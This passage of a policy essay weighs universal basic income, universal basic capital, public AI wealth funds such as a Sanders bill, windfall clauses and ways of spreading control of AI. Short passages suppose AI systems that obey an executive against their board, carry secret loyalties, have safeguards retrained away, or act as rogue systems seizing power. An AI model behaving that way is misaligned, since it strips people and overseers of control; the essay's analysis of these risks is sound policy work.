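If votes are proportional to shares, the poorer person's share of the vote rises from 9 to 25 per cent under the second policy and doesn't change under the first. But the richer person can still outvote the poorer one on everything. Spreading 40 per cent of the capital therefore gives people property without control of the companies, unless the law also lets minority shareholders block some decisions.

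The transfer of capital would also be harder to reverse quietly than the tax. If a later government abolishes the tax, the incomes go straight back to 100 and 10. To undo the transfer, it would have to take property from people who already own it.

But the effect of a single transfer can fade even if nobody repeals it. Suppose capital earns 10 per cent a year, and the richer person reinvests all their returns while the poorer person spends all of theirs. After 20 years, the poorer person's share of the capital has fallen from 25 per cent to under 5 per cent. A permanent 40 per cent tax on capital income, split equally between them, would still guarantee each at least 20 per cent of that income. For its effect to last, UBC has to keep giving people a stake in new capital, as Altman's plan for yearly contributions of shares would.

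### Who pays, and whether the payment grows

The effect of a UBI on inequality depends on who pays for it. Growiec and colleagues observe that giving everyone the same amount does not change the gaps between their incomes. If both people in the example receive an extra 10 from outside, their incomes rise to 110 and 20 and the gap stays at 90. The Gini coefficient still falls from 0.41 to 0.35, because the gap is smaller relative to the average income. The 40 per cent tax on capital income reduces the gap to 54 and the Gini to 0.25. If the government used the revenue to subsidise AI instead of paying a UBI, inequality would rise.

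A payment also has to grow with the economy. In the example, the tax funds a payment of 22 to each person. If all capital income then grows by 10 per cent a year for 20 years but the payment stays at 22, a tax of 6 per cent is enough to fund it. The richer person ends up with 655 and the poorer one with 85, which is nearly eight times as much, up from three times.

Growiec and colleagues therefore want governments to tie a UBI to total income from capital. They expect owners to lobby for slower growth in the payment, a cut people could easily miss. They argue that UBC needs no such rule because its value rises with the capital. That is true of shares in companies that keep growing, but new companies may take over much of the economy, and people's original shares give them no claim on those.

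Universal basic capital (UBC) also changes who owns the capital. In its most extreme form, everyone would own an equal share of all the machines. A 100 per cent tax on capital income, shared equally, would produce the same incomes but leave the machines with their current owners, who would have a strong incentive to hide income, move capital abroad or fight the tax.

### Reasons to hand out capital

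People could use a universal basic income to buy shares. Someone who worries about losing the payment could save half of it, while someone with urgent bills could spend it all. A government that hands out capital instead takes that choice away, so it needs a reason to think people would choose badly or that their choices would harm others.

Trammell and Ho offer several reasons to prefer a large national fund to individual saving. People who have always lived on wages may not realise how much they need to save before those wages disappear. Small savers may also earn lower returns than the fund would. The fund could also monitor companies and vote on their decisions, which is hardly worth the effort for someone with ten shares.

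The strongest reason to give people ownership rather than income is that one person's ownership may protect other people. Someone who sells a few shares to a billionaire barely changes who runs the country, so they have little reason not to sell. But if 100 million people do the same, a few buyers own everything. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protected both gun owners and their neighbours from oppression.

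This is why Growiec and colleagues say that people shouldn't be able to transfer their UBC shares or accumulate other people's. In 1992 Russia's government gave nearly every citizen a voucher that they could sell or exchange for shares in state companies. Many people quickly sold theirs, and managers and investment funds built up large holdings. A ban on selling vouchers wouldn't have prevented the rise of the country's richest oligarchs, because the 1995 auctions, in which a few bankers bought oil and metals companies cheaply, did more to create them. But a ban might have left ordinary Russians with more to lose from those auctions.

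If sales are banned, a parent with a sick child can't sell shares to pay for treatment, and an owner can't get rid of shares in a failing company. Growiec and colleagues mention a compromise that the economist John Roemer worked out in 1994. Citizens would receive coupons that they could exchange for shares in companies or mutual funds but not for money, so they could choose their investments but not cash them in.

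Ownership might also affect how fast companies replace their workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that lose customers when they automate. Suppose replacing a worker saves a firm $30, but the worker then spends $4 less at each of ten firms, including that one. The firm gains $26 by automating, while the ten firms together lose $10. A UBI increases every firm's sales, but the firm still saves $30 and loses $4 by automating, so it makes the same decision. If workers own shares, some of the $30 goes to people who will spend it, and the collective loss shrinks. In the model, worker ownership corrects part of the problem, and only a tax on automation corrects all of it.

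The problem is smaller if the owners spend or invest their extra profits, because other firms then recover some of their lost sales. It disappears under full automation, when no workers are left to replace. The model supports spreading shares during the transition, but after that the case for spreading them depends on the argument about power.

### What cash trials have found

Critics of a UBI have mostly worried that people would stop working. In the largest American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) found that, compared with that group, recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less, were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market, and earned about $1,500 a year less in total income, excluding the payments. In a German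 trial, just over 100 people received €1,200 a month for three years, and Bernhard and colleagues (2025) found no significant reduction in work. Growiec and colleagues, summarising this literature, report limited effects on work and gains in well-being and income security.

Whether people turn cash into capital matters more here. A companion study to the American trial found that recipients built up some savings but also took on more debt, so their net worth hardly changed. The German participants, who started out better off, saved roughly a third of the money. This fits the worry that people with the least wealth won't become owners by saving a UBI. But the poorer recipients had good reasons to spend the money, and people who expected the payments to last for life might behave differently.

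A trial in Kenya compared the two approaches more directly. Adults in some villages received about $0.75 a day for 12 years, those in others received it for two years, and those in a third group received about $500 at once, roughly the value of the two-year payments. Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found that the lump sum and the 12-year income both led people to start more businesses than the two-year income did. Many recipients of the 12-year income pooled it in savings clubs, which paid out to one member at a time. So a reliable income can become capital if people can pool it. But recipients were investing in shops and livestock, and small businesses might not be able to compete under full automation.

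No trial has taxed its participants to pay for the transfers, and none has been permanent. In all of them, recipients could still look for work, and most of their country's economy carried on as usual. If machines could do every job, it would hardly matter that a UBI made people work an hour less. The important questions would be whether people lived well without work and whether governments kept paying, and three-year experiments can't answer the second question.

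### Alaska's dividend and Norway's fund

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Jones and Marinescu (2018), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared the state with a combination of similar states and found no fall in the share of people with jobs, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000, which is too little to live on, so the result is little evidence of how a payment that replaced wages would affect work.

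In 2016, with oil revenue down, Alaska's governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, cutting it from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no constitutional right to the full amount, and that the dividend had to compete with other spending in each budget. Alaskans then elected a governor who had promised to restore the full dividend. But the 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, although prices had more than tripled. Some dividends in between were much larger.

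Alaska's constitution protects the principal of its sovereign wealth fund, which is worth a little over $100,000 per resident. So the state has kept its capital for decades, while residents' claim on the income has been easy to cut. Most of the money taken from the fund now pays for state services, even though Alaskans can vote and have a well-known yearly payment to defend. This is discouraging, though not disastrous, for anyone who wants to rely on such a fund.

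Norway has never paid a dividend from its fund. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of it a year, or roughly $9,000 per citizen, through the ordinary budget. Trammell and Ho see this as closer to universal basic services. Texas and New Mexico use their funds mainly for education, according to Fortune (2026).

Neither fund could have supported its people without other income. If Americans divided all their wealth equally, 3 per cent of each adult's share would be about $21,000 a year. A public fund that held a tenth of that wealth could pay each adult about $2,100 a year at the same rate. A fund can therefore replace wages only if automation makes capital much more valuable or the public owns a very large share of it.

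### Senator Sanders's fund

The most ambitious bill so far is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, whose text Senator Bernie Sanders released on 18 June 2026. It would take half of America's large AI companies through a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, on those with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that AI here includes data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as models. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

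The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current prices, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. A 5 per cent dividend would pay every American just over $1,000 a year, and Sanders hopes growth would eventually pay for health care, education and housing too.

That first dividend may be hard to collect. The private owners of the other half would also receive dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. NVIDIA's profits are running at about $260 billion a year, and OpenAI is losing money. The fund could sell shares to make up the difference, but it would lose the votes attached to them. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government wouldn't have paid for the shares, but everyone who relied on the dividend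 would still lose income.

The bill gives more weight to control than to cash. A commission of seven people would vote the public's shares and could block decisions that it thought would harm Americans. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. A majority of four could decide how to vote half the shares in every leading AI company. Citizens would have much more power over AI than a UBI could give them if the commissioners answered to the public, but a party or president that captured the commission would gain power over the whole industry.

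When Sanders released the bill, Roll Call (2026) reported that it didn't yet have a number and was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, though the general idea had supporters in both parties and in the industry. President Trump also called for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, without mentioning AI. Since then, the government has taken shares in steel, rare earth and chip companies, but no formal fund exists. Leddy cites Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who says an executive order can't create one.

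### What AI companies have offered

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a "Public Wealth Fund" with a stake in AI. In Britain, the Labour politician Liam Byrne has argued for a national fund that would pay citizens a dividend. Neither proposal has become legislation. A public fund that buys a small stake at the market price threatens a company's owners much less than one that takes half the company for nothing.

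Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests different policies for different levels of unemployment. At around 10 per cent, it would prioritise expanded unemployment insurance, with extra help for particular industries. If AI caused unprecedented unemployment, governments would need new taxes and new ways to share the revenue, which might include a basic income, wealth funds or shares for citizens. Anthropic is less certain about this case and doesn't choose among these options.

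Its chief executive, Amodei, has been more specific about who might pay. Hogg (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* that Amodei would fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. Amodei also wants wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job, and tax breaks for companies that avoid layoffs.

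The tax breaks would make sense only for a while. If a worker costs $50,000 a year and a machine can do the same job for $10,000, the government would need to pay the company $40,000 a year to keep the worker. It could instead give the $40,000 to the worker and let them stay at home. Keeping the job might be worthwhile if the worker valued it for its own sake or expected the machine to fail, but it wouldn't make sense as a permanent way to share income.

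### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI developers make a binding commitment in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The share rises as profits grow relative to world output. In its illustration, a company gives away nothing from profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that.

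On that scale, NVIDIA would owe about $1.4 billion a year, or 0.5 per cent of its profits. A company that earned 5 per cent of world output, about $6 trillion, would owe nearly $1 trillion, or about $120 for everyone on earth. Signing the clause costs a company almost nothing while such profits look unlikely, and the clause could benefit people in countries that have no AI companies to tax. The benefit to each person would be modest, though, unless profits became enormous.

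A company that adopts a windfall clause may want to change the terms as the profits get closer. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and assigned anything beyond that to its non-profit parent. When it reorganised in October 2025, it dropped the cap, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26 per cent, which may turn out to be worth a great deal. Giving an outside party the right to sue would make a windfall clause stronger, but the clause would still be close to philanthropy on Trammell and Ho's scale because the owners would keep control of the capital.

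### When the regulator owns the company

Public ownership gives a government a reason to protect the companies it is supposed to regulate. DeHaven argues that the state already buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, and can't remain neutral if it also owns part of them. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the state would also have a reason never to let the companies fail.

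Suppose a safety rule would reduce the value of AI companies by 10 per cent. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, or about $2,000 per American, and everyone's dividend might fall by $100 a year. Officials would hesitate to adopt the rule, and voters might hesitate to support it. Voters might also hesitate under UBC, since people who own AI shares directly want them to go up too.

Governments already have some of this conflict. The US federal corporate tax takes 21 per cent of profits, so the treasury gains when an AI company does well. But the tax covers every industry, so if a rule hurts AI companies, the treasury might recover some of the lost revenue from companies the rule helps. A fund that owns only AI companies would have no gains elsewhere to offset its losses.

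Norway avoids most of the problem. Its fund invests only abroad and may not own more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in any company, so it has little to gain from weak regulation at home. For the same reason, the fund gives Norwegians almost no control over companies in Norway. DeHaven also points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources that their governments already owned or controlled, while Sanders would take shares from private investors.

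A government can't easily have both the control Sanders wants and the distance Norway keeps. It could reduce the conflict by giving safety regulators a separate budget and fixed terms, or by holding AI shares as a small part of a broad fund. The broad fund would be the safer way to provide income, but it would do much less to stop a few owners from ruling, because a fund with 2 per cent of every company can't outvote the main owners.

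### Why DeepMind's economists prefer a negative income tax

Policies that protect people's incomes don't necessarily give them more say. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess 11 policies on four separate criteria: welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, robustness across scenarios, and feasibility. In the example of the two people, the tax and the transfer of capital would score the same on income but not on agency. Both economists work at Google DeepMind, though the DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, says its pieces aren't Google's official view.

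A DeepMind paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated multi-agent method to compare 24 policies in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that needs no labour. It recommends starting with a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy, as a "least regret" strategy that can be adapted as events unfold.

A negative income tax pays people whose income is low and taxes everyone else. If $G$ is the guaranteed income, $t$ is the tax rate and $x$ is a person's own income, the government pays them

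$$G - tx$$

and collects tax when this is negative. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a rate of 50 per cent, someone with no income receives $12,000. A person who earns $10,000 receives $7,000 and has $17,000 in total, and one who earns $24,000 neither pays nor receives anything. If AI cuts a translator's earnings from $40,000 to $10,000, the translator goes from paying $8,000 to receiving $7,000, and nobody has to prove that AI was the cause.

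A negative income tax could be a good choice when the pace of automation is uncertain. The government makes few payments if automation stalls, and payments grow without a new law if it speeds up, though the need for revenue grows too. A UBI of $12,000 with a 50 per cent tax on all other income would leave everyone with the same amount as this negative income tax. The only difference is that the negative income tax doesn't send cheques to people who would pay back more than $12,000 in tax, which makes the budget look smaller and may make the policy easier to pass.

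Under full automation, most people without capital would have no income except the amount guaranteed by a negative income tax. The rules would also have to count gains on unsold shares as income, or a billionaire who reinvested everything might qualify for a payment. A negative income tax is a sensible way to prevent poverty during the transition, but it gives nobody a share or a vote in a company, so someone who fears rule by the owners would want to add ownership.

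### What voters have supported

Americans were closely divided on a UBI before AI could do much office work. In a 2018 poll by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48 per cent supported one for workers who lost their jobs to AI. Among supporters, 80 per cent wanted companies that benefited from AI to pay for it through higher taxes, and 46 per cent were willing to pay higher taxes themselves. The Pew Research Center found in 2020 that 45 per cent favoured paying every adult citizen $1,000 a month and 54 per cent opposed it. Two thirds of adults under 30 were in favour.

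In a 2016 referendum, 77 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a basic income. Like the Americans in these polls, most of them could expect to keep earning wages. People who no longer expected to might vote very differently, but by then the owners of capital would have more money to spend on the campaign.

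## Spreading control of AI itself

A basic income or a share certificate gives people a claim on what AI produces, but others may still decide what the strongest systems do and who can use them. Suppose every citizen owns an equal share of an AI company and receives $20,000 a year from it, but only the company's executives can use its best model. The executives could ask it how to weaken a regulator, win an election or dilute the citizens' shares, and the citizens would have no adviser good enough to help them resist.

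Drago and Laine want people to own power instead of borrowing it. Someone who uses a model through a company's website is borrowing power, because the company can close the account. Someone with a copy of the model and a computer to run it on owns that power until newer models make the copy useless. Some proposals would let people own AI in this way, while others would leave it with companies and governments and limit what they can do with it.

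### Competition law

Competition law is meant to keep customers free to switch suppliers. If an AI developer rents its computing from one cloud company and would have to rewrite its software to switch, the cloud company can raise prices or favour its own models. A rule that makes switching easier reduces this power without breaking up the company.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act puts duties of this kind on "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses find hard to avoid. The act had its first review in April 2026. Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, reports that many respondents wanted it to cover AI and cloud computing, but that officials would concentrate on enforcing the existing rules. On 8 December, the European Commission named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers under the existing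 rules (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). According to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*, the Commission found that proprietary technical features make it hard for customers to switch. The companies have six months to comply.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *EU's Cloud "Gatekeeper" Designation Is Another Overreach Under the DMA* (2026) objects that businesses don't use the cloud to reach consumers the way they use an app store, and that ordinary antitrust law could deal with any real harm. The Open Markets Institute had complained in April that the European Commission was doing too little to adapt the Digital Markets Act to new technologies. American courts have been cautious too. In September 2025 a judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute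 its Gemini app, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

Competition law gives customers a choice of supplier. That helps a translation agency a good deal, but it does little for someone who has no money or who objects to something all the suppliers are doing.

### Guaranteed computing power

In 2024 Altman wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. As TechSpot quotes him, everyone would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. The idea is attractive because people would receive something productive that they could use for their own projects, instead of waiting for a payment.

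Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, doubt that anyone knows how to apportion computing power. If each person gets a fixed amount, it will lose value as computing gets cheaper. An amount worth $1,000 a month today will sell for $28 a month after ten years if prices fall by 30 per cent a year. It will still do as much work as before, but everyone else's machines will do far more. A fixed percentage of all computing would keep its value much better, but owners would have to hand over part of every new data centre.

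People given a slice of a company's model would also depend on the company, which still runs the machines. In March 2026 Altman described a more ordinary arrangement, in which people buy intelligence "on a meter", like water or electricity (Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026)). He now also favours collective ownership of either computing or shares. Weeks argues in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that private schemes of this kind could replace citizenship with dependence on a corporation. A legal right to computing on publicly owned machines would avoid that, though people would then depend on the state.

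No country guarantees computing power to all its citizens. Existing public schemes mostly serve researchers and firms. The American government began giving scientists computing time through a pilot in 2024, and the EU's AI Factories offer start-ups time on public supercomputers. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced funding for a European think tank to work out a "Right to AI", with results due in 2027. Tech Policy Press points out that this idea resembles CalCompute, a public computing cluster proposed in a California bill that OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto. A later California law revived the plan for CalCompute but made it depend on future funding.

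### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Publishing them gives people a copy that no company can switch off, and competition from these free models holds down prices. Drago and Laine worry about an AI worker that costs $20,000 a year. An employer could easily afford one to replace a clerk, but the clerk couldn't afford one to start a rival business. Lower prices make that situation less likely to last.

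Even a free model needs a computer to run on. Data centres run models more cheaply than home computers do because they pool requests from many users, while a powerful chip at home sits idle most of the day. Drago and Laine therefore also want shared data centres that can prove to customers that nobody is reading their data, and better tools for groups that want to train models together over the internet. But even if everyone has the same model, a company with a million chips can run far more copies than a family with one.

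Open weights also depend on somebody paying to train a model and then giving it away. The best open models are only a few months behind closed ones, but their developers could stop publishing weights at any time. The EU's AI Act encourages publication a little by exempting open models from some paperwork, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them once they are published, and users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

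### Agents loyal to one person

Most developers train a model to follow the company's idea of good behaviour. Drago and Laine want agents that learn one person's goals, taste and judgement in detail and act only for that person. If a travel company's agent earns a $30 commission on a $200 hotel room, it has a reason to recommend that room over an equally good one at $170. An agent loyal to the traveller would book the cheaper room. Such agents could also read contracts, negotiate and tell politicians what their owners want.

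Under this plan, the agent's earnings belong to its owner, and the state taxes the owner instead of the agent. This works as long as the owner's knowledge adds something. Under full automation it might add nothing, and the agent would then earn only the return on its computing power. Someone who owned no computing power would get very little, however loyal the agent was.

Perfect loyalty would also be dangerous, because an agent that did whatever its owner wanted would help its owner poison someone. The law has so far dealt with the simpler problem of whether a rival company's assistant can work properly on someone's phone. The European Commission has consulted on rules to make Android work with other companies' AI services, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes first Digital Markets Act review*.

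### Binding officials, executives and owners

If AI systems replace the officials who might have stalled or resigned, developers could build some of that reluctance into the systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that models refuse to help with a coup even when the developer's own executives ask for it, and that auditors check models for secret loyalties. But an order to send troops into a city could be part of a coup or a lawful response to a riot, and a model that guessed wrong could help end a democracy or leave it undefended. Whoever controls a model's training could also remove its rule against helping with coups.

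The EU's AI Act already bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but it doesn't apply to military or national security systems. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, considers this kind of exemption a serious weakness. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues that militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI, and that governments will exempt them from safety rules by default. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a company acting alone will struggle to impose limits.

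Outsiders can't enforce any rule on a model they don't know about. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is a useful start, but it wouldn't reveal that an executive had used an unreleased model to plan a lobbying campaign. The EU's Digital Services Act has covered ChatGPT since August (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), but that law concerns services the public can use. Developers object that disclosure could help rivals and thieves. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce that risk, but officials would then know things the public didn't.

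Some AI companies have tried to limit their owners' power by giving votes to people with no financial stake. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as described in 2023, was due to choose most of the company's board, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. A fully automated company wouldn't need staff, so its board could dismiss a chief executive without fearing a walkout. But the dismissal might have no effect if the company's AI systems obeyed the chief executive.

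### Drago and Laine's programme

Drago and Laine combine many of these measures because they don't expect good institutions to survive on their own. They expect governments that stop needing their people to lose interest in reform just when it matters most. Their programme has three parts, which they call "avert", "diffuse" and "democratize".

They put averting catastrophe first because they think a large enough disaster would make voters accept emergency powers that governments would never give back. They want governments to pay for protective technology on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid vaccines. This would include ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems, monitoring of sewage for new diseases, and AI that rewrites old software to remove its flaws. They would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check who their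 customers are.

Diffusion means building tools that make people more productive, so that employers and governments keep needing people, and later giving everyone a loyal AI agent. The proposal would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares and from serving as executives or directors. A company could easily evade the ban if a human director could sign whatever an AI recommended, but a court could still hold that director responsible.

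Proposals to democratise institutions include stricter rules on campaign money and corruption, and faster courts and legislatures. Speed matters because an automated government could carry out an unlawful policy in a week, long before a court that takes two years could rule against it.

The programme depends more on central authority than its language suggests, because only a government could run the projects and enforce the bans. Drago and Laine argue that protective technology would remove the main excuse for concentrating power. But a government that no longer needed its people might not carry out the rest of the programme, so the programme depends heavily on how long people can stay useful.

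### Steering technology towards people

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that societies can choose which machines inventors build. A hospital, for example, could buy software that replaces nurses or software that helps nurses do some of a doctor's work. Profit alone won't reliably lead employers to choose the second kind, partly because American tax law favours spending on equipment over wages. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to correct this bias, subsidise technology that complements workers, and give workers more say over how employers use it.

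Trammell and Patel agree that policy can encourage such technology, but they call this approach hopeless as a permanent solution because ever-rising wages would eventually make it worth building machines that replace people. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and the machine costs $1 million. If wages rise by 3 per cent a year and the machine's price stays the same, replacing the worker starts to pay after about a century. If the machine's price also falls by 30 per cent a year, replacement starts to pay in just under eight years.

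A tax that doubled the price of the machine would delay replacement by 23 years in the slow case, but by less than two years in the fast one. Steering is therefore much more useful when machines get cheaper slowly. Trammell and Patel's argument shows that steering can't prevent replacement forever, but the delay may still be worthwhile.

Drago and Laine concede that steering is temporary, but they want the extra time it would give. If everyone lost their job within a single election cycle, voters might have no chance to respond. A slower change would let more people acquire skills, savings and businesses of their own before losing their jobs. In April 2025 they noted that, on the trend at the time, it would be almost nine years before AI could complete year-long software tasks with 80 per cent reliability. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so the time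 available may be shorter.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin's idea, usually written "d/acc", is to speed up technologies that are better for protecting people than for attacking them, and that don't put anyone in charge. He argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, because when attack is easy, people fight until the strongest wins or accept a protector who then stays in power.

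Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends without lockdowns. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Filters in most buildings halve that to 1.5. Pocket devices then warn people when the virus is in the air, and 60 per cent of them respond by wearing masks and staying home when ill, which cuts the number of people they infect by two thirds. The average falls to 0.9, so the outbreak shrinks. Nobody has to find out who released the virus, and the government doesn't have to watch anyone.

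AI safety researchers objected that superintelligence might arrive in a few years, long before the world had installed the filters. Buterin considers this the most convincing criticism of his first essay on the subject, and offers two ways to gain time. The milder one is to make people pay for the harm their AI does. He would hold users liable, along with companies that have enough money to pay, and perhaps the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses in an attack. Owner liability would give a power company, for example, a good reason to secure its computers.

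If liability weren't enough, he would equip industrial AI chips to stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. The permit would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. This plan treats countries more equally than one in which the United States wins the race and then dictates terms to China.

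The pause would be easiest to use before full automation. Once machines grew the food and ran the hospitals, switching off 90 per cent of the industrial chips could itself cause a disaster. Any one of the three bodies could threaten to cause it by withholding its signature, which would give each of them enormous power.

Buterin considers both measures stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. For a task that costs $100 million to cost $1,000 five years later, its price would have to halve every 3.6 months. If it halved every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib estimate for training costs, the same drop would take 11 years. Restrictions might work for longer than he expects, but they would still eventually stop working.

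Defensive acceleration also needs funding, because a free vaccine design helps everyone but earns its inventor nothing. Buterin hopes that new ways to fund this work can avoid both central planning and popularity contests, but nobody has tried them on anything as large as supplying the world with air filters. Many technologies are also hard to classify as defensive or offensive. An AI that finds flaws in software, for example, helps attackers or defenders, depending on who uses it first.

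### Whether to disperse strong AI or guard it

Bostrom gives the clearest argument for restriction in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some cities would probably have been destroyed by now, even if most people were peaceful. If strong AI makes some weapon that easy to build, wide access to the AI would be disastrous. A company that keeps a model's weights private can refuse dangerous requests, ban a user and correct a fault for everyone overnight, but nobody can do that once a million people have copies.

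People who accept this argument have proposed drastic controls. Drago and Laine describe a plan from the campaign group PauseAI in which a global authority would decide who could train any model with more than a billion parameters. Even GPT-2, a model from 2019, exceeded that limit. Bostrom has discussed a world in which everyone wears a camera and microphone that AI monitors for signs of an attack.

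Drago and Laine reply that such an authority would control both the strongest technology and, once AI did the work, the whole economy. They compare it to the Soviet state, which was supposed to wither away and instead gave Stalin his power. Wide access might also protect people from AI systems with goals of their own, since it would be harder for a rogue system to take over a world full of other capable systems. They accept that this protection fails if the rogue system can improve itself extremely quickly.

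Concentrating control of AI could be about as dangerous as dispersing it. Suppose five organisations guard the strongest AI, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of using it to seize power. The chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent a year. If a million people have the AI instead, and each has a one in 10 million chance a year of causing a catastrophe with it, the total risk is also about 10 per cent a year. Vaccines and secure software that stopped nine attacks in ten would cut the risk from dispersal to about 1 per cent, but wouldn't stop one of the five organisations from seizing power. Strict inspections that made each organisation ten times less likely to seize power would instead cut the risk from concentration to about 1 per cent.

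Nobody knows the real probabilities, but some facts would clearly favour one side.

| | Favours dispersal | Favours restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence | Defences are cheap and already in place | One attacker can do damage that nobody can repair |
| Copying | Others match a guarded model within months | Guarding the weights gains years for defenders |
| Self-improvement | Leads grow slowly | One system can outgrow all the others in weeks |
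| Supervision | Nobody can check the guards | Outsiders can inspect and replace them |

Publishing AI models may help defenders more in some fields than in others. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the correction to every customer, although hospitals and waterworks often run old programs that nobody maintains. Biological viruses are harder to defend against because they spread by themselves, while a vaccine needs trials and factories. This difference is a reason to publish models that are good at programming sooner than models that are good at designing viruses, if developers can separate the two abilities.

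Trammell and Patel suggested that the ability to cause destruction might help ordinary people keep a say in politics. A reader of their essay replied that this is a poor reason to spread dangerous abilities, because an engineered virus kills people but hardly threatens a state that runs on machines. Such a state might even decide that a large, free population is a danger to it.

One compromise is to let nearly everyone use a model while its developer guards the weights. Most leading models already work this way, which gives people much of the benefit and leaves the developer able to stop an attack. It also lets the developer cut off a critic or keep a better model for itself. The law could reduce that power by requiring developers to offer all customers equal terms, give reasons for closing an account and allow appeals. Developers could also publish weights after a delay, once defences against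 a model's worst uses were in place. A delay achieves little if another company publishes the weights of an equally good model three months later, so all the leading developers, including those in China, would have to agree to it.

Another compromise is to have several developers under common rules, with inspectors from more than one country. A customer or government that one developer cut off could turn to another, and each developer would have a reason to report rivals that cheated. But the developers might write the rules to keep out newcomers, or act together against everyone else. Having more developers would make collusion harder, but it would also make a dangerous mistake more likely.

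In 2025, Bostrom proposed almost the reverse of competition law. As Trammell and Patel describe his plan, the leading countries would merge their AI projects into a few giant companies, or even one, which would sell shares to the public and be regulated like a utility. This could end the race between developers and still spread the profits. But people would have no other supplier to turn to, so their safety would depend on whether shareholders and regulators could overrule the people running the AI.
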